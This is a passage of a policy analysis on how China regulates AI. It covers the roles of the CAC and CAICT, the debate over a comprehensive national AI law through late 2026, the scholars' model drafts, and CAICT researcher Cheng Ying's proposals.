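Sheehan's 2026 account, which labels the CAC "The Regulator" and MIIT "Tech Support", fits the evidence on regulation better. The CAC set up the systems for registering models and testing them before release, while bodies such as CAICT do much of the technical work that informs and supports the rules. CAICT could therefore still matter a good deal.

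Only the government departments can stop a service. A provider can't lawfully offer a covered service without completing the required assessment and filing. MIIT is among the enforcers of the Measures, so a bad CAICT result could in theory lead the ministry to act, but CAICT itself can only withhold a certificate.

CAICT's main advantage as a tester is its access to companies. In December 2024 the AIIA released safety commitments signed by 17 major Chinese AI companies, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. CAICT and the technology company Ant Group also jointly tested a DeepSeek model and found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, ChinAI reported. Companies may disclose more about a model's weaknesses to a tester that cannot punish them.

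The coding tests are weaker evidence of access, because all 15 models were open-source and CAICT could have downloaded them like anyone else. The CAC's side also has access to companies. It can inspect them and receives their assessment reports, and many of the largest developers helped draft the standard.

The CAC is also closer than CAICT to the top of the party. Xi Jinping used to chair the party commission it serves, and Sheehan reports that Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, now chairs it. CAICT reports to MIIT, which Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees.

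CAICT may also gain influence through the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together several institutions that work on AI safety. The association represents China in international discussions of AI safety, and the Carnegie Endowment credits it with raising the standing of experts who worry about catastrophic risks. People told Sheehan that it comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates AI policy across the ministries. This link could bring CAICT's experts closer to senior officials, but Sheehan finds it unclear whether the association has any power beyond that of its members.

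## CAICT and the debate over a national AI law

China has no single, comprehensive law on AI. Officials and scholars have discussed one since 2023, and the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee would have to pass it. CAICT has joined the discussion, but its statements as an institute are general. The most detailed proposals from inside CAICT come from a researcher who wrote under their own name.

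### What a national law would add

A national AI law would outrank the ministry rules that now govern AI. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), argues that the low rank of existing rules limits what they can cover and which methods regulators can use. Zhou made the argument in Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' *人工智能法* (2024), a collection of short journal articles about what an AI law should contain. For example, the Interim Measures rely mainly on penalties in other laws, while an AI law could create its own penalties.

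A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that commits the state to encouraging innovation and tightening its oversight of ethics, risks and security. According to Legal 500's overview for lawyers, *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the provision sets no detailed duties for companies but gives later rules a basis in law.

A national law could also cover more kinds of AI. Han Xuzhi, another contributor to the 2024 collection, points out that the CAC's rules deal with online services, rather than products such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, because the agency's remit is limited. Han wants the law to cover the development, supply and use of both products and services, with exemptions for pure research, free open-source models, personal use and military use.

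Finally, a law could settle which agency does what. Several departments now regulate AI, each in its own field. *人工智能立法* (Xu Wei and Zhang Limei, 2024) lists uncertainty over who regulates AI as one of five weaknesses of the current system. Zhou Hui wants the law to name a lead authority for AI so that companies don't answer to several agencies for the same thing.

### From the 2023 plan to the November 2026 statement

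The State Council's legislative plan for 2023 included preparations to submit a draft AI law to the legislature's Standing Committee. The government has still not published a draft.

By late 2024 the legislature's approach was "tolerant, cautious and gradual", and it saw a need to build more consensus, according to MLex's *China treads carefully on AI legislation amid US rivalry* (2024). Some of its members wanted faster progress. In June 2025 the newspaper Legal Daily reported on its front page that several deputies had proposed drafting an AI law, according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law*.

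The legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, according to Legal 500. An entry in a yearly plan doesn't guarantee a draft, as the 2023 plan shows. Cao (2026) reports in *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* that in October 2025 the party's Central Committee also called for better AI laws, regulations and policies in its recommendations for the 2026–30 national plan.

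Official language became firmer during 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised only to speed up research on legislation for AI and other fields. On 31 July a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, said China would speed up the legislative process for the "AI Law", according to IT之家's technology news report *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

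On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the agency's innovation department, gave more detail. Wang said that China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. It would also set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle. Caixin, which reported both Wang's remarks and the justice minister's, mentioned no date for a draft.

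Wang also promised transition periods, compliance guidance and regulatory sandboxes for particular industries, according to 凤凰网's news article *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). A sandbox lets companies test a product under supervision before the ordinary rules fully apply. In return, developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

The next day a senior prosecutor, Liu Taizong, told a conference that prosecutors would work with legislators and government agencies on legal frameworks "such as the AI law", according to China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026). By late 2026 officials were therefore working on a national law, but they had not published a text or timetable.

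### The expert drafts

Without an official text, the debate has centred on model laws written by scholars. These expert drafts have no official standing.

A CASS team led by Zhou Hui released the first version of its Model Law in August 2023. Its main tool is a "negative list" of risky AI activities that would need a government permit. In version 2.0, providers of AI outside the list would only have to file details with the authorities once they had enough users. Developers doing only research would not have to file.

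The first version also called for a yearly "social responsibility report" on each foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses. An independent body made up mainly of outsiders would write the report. The draft left open what would go on the list, and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI observed in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) that the law's balance between safety and innovation would depend on what officials put there.

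Scholars from seven universities, led by China University of Political Science and Law, wrote a second proposal, known as the scholars' draft. It would place extra duties on "critical AI", which covers three groups:

- AI used in critical infrastructure;
- AI with a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity;
- foundation models above a certain level of capability.

Developers and providers of critical AI would have to assess safety risks, disclose them and prepare for emergencies. The draft would exempt scientific research and free open-source AI, and reduce the liability of companies that followed the rules. In October 2026 Caixin reported another proposal, from Zhejiang University.

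Scholars' drafts sometimes directly shape official ones, but they can also go out of date. According to DigiChina, a government office asked a CASS team to work on personal information protection, and it produced a draft law in 2005. The official effort then stalled for years. Little of the team's draft survived in the law that took effect in 2021, because technology and other laws had changed too much.

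### CAICT's statements on legislation

In the preface to *互联网法治研究报告（2025年）* (2025), a CAICT report on internet law, the institute's Internet Law Research Center recommends getting the "rhythm and pace" of legislation right, so that law can support China's digital development. The report's outlook for 2026 has a heading about "steadily" building a system of AI law. Both passages give the institute's own view, which favours a measured pace. Neither shows whether it supports a single AI law, because a country could build such a system steadily with or without one.

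The centre also calls the European Union's AI Act a landmark. It describes a pattern abroad of passing a comprehensive law and then adding detailed rules, without recommending that China do the same.

Another institutional publication, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), concentrates on what companies should do. In the preface, CAICT argues that AI risks are more varied and harder to test for than traditional cybersecurity risks, and that older management methods don't fit them well. It concludes that industry urgently needs a practical framework. CAICT's 2023 report on governing large models had a similar practical focus. Companies can follow such a framework before any law exists, but CAICT's call for one doesn't show that it opposes a law.

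The AIIA, the industry alliance that CAICT leads, has also discussed legislation. Its policy and law group worked with CAICT on a forum about the risks of general-purpose AI and the law, and on an industry seminar about AI legislation. Reports of both appeared in early 2024. The events let companies discuss a possible law, but holding them doesn't commit the alliance or CAICT to supporting one.

Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at CAICT's policy and economics institute, is much more specific in the 2024 collection. Cheng assumes that China will have a "foundational" AI law and proposes that it set out broad provisions and leave the details to legislation for each industry. Industry laws would cover, for example, road tests for self-driving cars and responsibility for mistakes by medical AI.

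One of Cheng's reasons is that companies already find the rules confusing. They told researchers that assessments of large models and ethics reviews partly overlapped and were hard to tell apart. Cheng wants the law to create a unified assessment system and specify which agencies are responsible. The 2026 ethics measures later addressed part of this problem by letting some projects skip a second review.

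Cheng also worries that strict rules for every kind of AI would slow down an industry that is still catching up with its foreign rivals. The law should therefore concentrate on high-risk AI and foundation models, taking account of how people use a system, what it can do and how many users it has. Other proposals would help companies more directly:

- **Training data:** Chinese developers rely heavily on foreign open-source datasets, partly because copyright restricts access to good Chinese material. The law should let them train models on copyrighted works without permission or payment, provided that the training transforms the work and doesn't unreasonably harm the owner.
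- **Liability:** The law should divide responsibility between those who make a foundation model and those who build on it. Current rules put most of the burden on service providers, which may have little control over the model. Open-source models should be exempt.
- **Small companies:** The law should simplify filing and reduce testing costs, because identical rules for everyone can give large companies an advantage.

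Cheng would leave room for new government coordinating bodies, since general-purpose models don't fit neatly within any one agency's remit. This is more open-ended than Zhou Hui's plan for a lead authority with listed duties.

Cheng's article is good evidence that at least one CAICT policy researcher supported a comprehensive law in 2024, but weaker evidence of the institute's view, because Cheng published it as an individual in an academic journal. CAICT has no clearly documented institutional position on whether China should pass a comprehensive law now.

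### A single law now or separate rules first

The case for a single law rests on the gaps and overlaps in the current rules. Each new ministry rule deals with one technology or use, so companies may face several procedures for the same model while some products fall outside the rules. Only the legislature can give all agencies one set of definitions and duties that outranks their own rules.

The best argument against a comprehensive AI law is that China can fix many of these problems without one. The legislature can amend existing statutes, as it did with the Cybersecurity Law. In an interview in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin suggest turning the rules on algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment into higher-level legislation when the time is right. A comprehensive law might also leave the hardest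 questions to later rules. Zheng Zhifeng, who expects such a law, warned in 2024 that it could not solve every problem the industry faces.

The case for waiting is that AI is changing quickly and its risks differ greatly between industries. Zhi and Dai favour rules for particular sectors first and a comprehensive law once conditions are ready. Court cases, local laws and pilot schemes would meanwhile show which rules work. China has already moved from local experiments to national standards for self-driving cars and AI in finance, according to *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) likewise recommends "moving fast in small steps", because the wider effects of a new technology may take years to become visible.

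Supporters of a single law can reply that it need not settle the details. Zhang Linghan (2024), in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?*, proposes a law of general provisions that legislators would improve step by step, with regulators adjusting the risk categories as the technology changes. Waiting also leaves companies to deal with overlapping rules.

Cheng agrees with supporters of a single law on the need for common definitions and a unified system of assessment, and with those who would wait on the need for separate rules for each industry and room to experiment. But Cheng's proposals on copyright and liability are quite specific for a law that is supposed to be broad. Zhi and Dai also see these two subjects as urgent gaps, but would fill them first through the existing system of sector legislation. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether to solve such problems in the national law or before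 it.

The institute's call for the right "rhythm and pace" sounds closer to Zhi and Dai's position, but it is too general to show that CAICT agrees with them. The call also fits the planning agency's November 2026 promise to work on comprehensive legislation and narrower rules at the same time.
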